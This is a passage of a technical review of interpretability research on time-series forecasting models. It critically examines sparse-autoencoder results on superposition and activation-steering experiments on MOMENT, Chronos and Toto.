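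An unrelated work also called *TimeSAE* studies the residual stream of MOMENT. Its SAE sets 99.9% of features to zero and explains 79% of the variance. The unexplained 21% could contain much of what the output head uses or almost none of it, so the effect on MOMENT's output would be a more useful figure. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* reports features that align with coherent temporal patterns in a model that Yıldırım identifies as Chronos-2.

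### Do forecasters need superposition?

SAEs became popular because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The example SAE similarly fits three directions into two dimensions. Yıldırım argues that forecasters don't need superposition to do well on standard benchmarks.

Yıldırım trained L1 SAEs on the MLP hidden units of a single-layer PatchTST with a residual stream 16 to 128 numbers wide. The SAEs had half as many features as there were hidden units, the same number, or four times as many. If the units held many overlapping features, the largest SAE should have preserved forecasts much better than the smallest. Across eight datasets and four forecast lengths, the difference averaged only 0.214%.

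The Electricity dataset gives the strongest support. At a forecast length of 96 steps, zeroing all the MLP's hidden units raised the squared error by 131.4%, while replacing them with the half-size SAE's reconstruction raised it by 3.28%. So 128 features, with an average of 2.5 active at a time, preserved about 97.5% of the MLP's benefit. On ETTh1 at 192 steps, zeroing the same units raised the error by only 2.4%, so differences between dictionary sizes would be hard to detect there.

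Yıldırım's other two tests are weaker. Yıldırım writes in the abstract that large parts of the oversized dictionaries stayed inactive, but this happened only on the Traffic dataset, at three of its four forecast lengths. On the other datasets, at most 7% of features were inactive. Yıldırım acknowledges that most features fired but argues that they had no function.

In the last test, multiplying the ten most active features by five moved forecasts by 0.031 standardised units on average. Yıldırım calls this minimal, but on Electricity at 336 steps the shift was 0.061, or 23% of the model's average absolute error. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, it was 4% of that error. Small effects from single features wouldn't rule out superposition, since a network could store many overlapping features that each matter a little.

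The argument also depends on the one-layer model being competitive. It nearly matches the published three-layer PatchTST on Weather and Electricity, but its squared error is 5% to 8% higher on Traffic and 16% higher on ETTh2 at 336 steps. Yıldırım attributes such gaps to the lack of tuning for each dataset. That may be right, but a deeper model might also use richer features on those datasets.

None of this settles the question for models trained on many kinds of series. In Chronos-T5-Large, about 4,400 SAE features (54%) were active at the last encoder block, which has 1,024 dimensions. This could reflect superposition, or an SAE that splits a few continuous quantities into many features, as with the hours on the circle. One way to tell these apart is to check whether groups of features respond to neighbouring values of the same quantity.

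### Steering trend and periodicity

Steering doesn't require an SAE. Wiliński and colleagues took two sets of synthetic series, such as sine waves and constant series, and computed the median activation of each set at every layer and position. The difference between the medians is the steering vector S, which they added to the model's states while it ran:

h ← h + λS

Researchers gave MOMENT and Chronos constant series and steered the models towards a periodic pattern, a rising trend or both. The outputs changed accordingly. They had to steer every position, not just one, but using the mean instead of the median made no notable difference. They also steered heartbeat recordings from the normal class to the abnormal one.

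The constant input makes this an easy test. With λ = 1, the value that worked for MOMENT, adding the difference between the states of sine waves and constant series to a constant series' state gives roughly a typical sine wave's state, so copying the whole state from a sine wave would have much the same effect. The result shows that these states influence the output, but not that the model has one direction for periodicity that works on any series. A better test of that would be to add periodicity to a noisy series with a trend and check that the trend remains.

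Chronos needed a λ of about 0.1, but this doesn't make it ten times as sensitive as a model that needs a λ of 1, because the lengths of S and of the states differ between models. Each addition also stays in the residual stream, so adding 0.1 times S at each of 24 layers could total 2.4 times S if the layers' vectors were similar. *EIDOS* (2026) makes strengths easier to compare by scaling S to length 1 and multiplying it by the average length of the states in that layer. At a strength of 0.1, the added vector is then one tenth as long as the average state.

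*time2time* (2025) steers forecasts with real events by transferring statistics of the activations, such as their mean, from stock-market crashes to calm periods at layer 8 of Toto and Chronos. The forecasts then turn downwards. A crash differs from a calm period in trend, volatility and recent values, and any of these differences could cause the downturn. Transferring statistics from a steady decline with normal volatility would show whether the forecasts respond to anything specific to a crash.

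*TimeSAE* reports that steering single SAE features in MOMENT shifts forecasts linearly, and takes this as confirmation that the model represents dynamics as directions. But a random direction would pass this test too, because under a linear head, adding any vector to the final state shifts the forecast in proportion to the vector's length, ignoring normalisation, and small changes in earlier layers behave nearly the same way. A feature for trend should change the slope of the forecast more than random directions of equal length do, while leaving the period and height of the daily cycle roughly unchanged.
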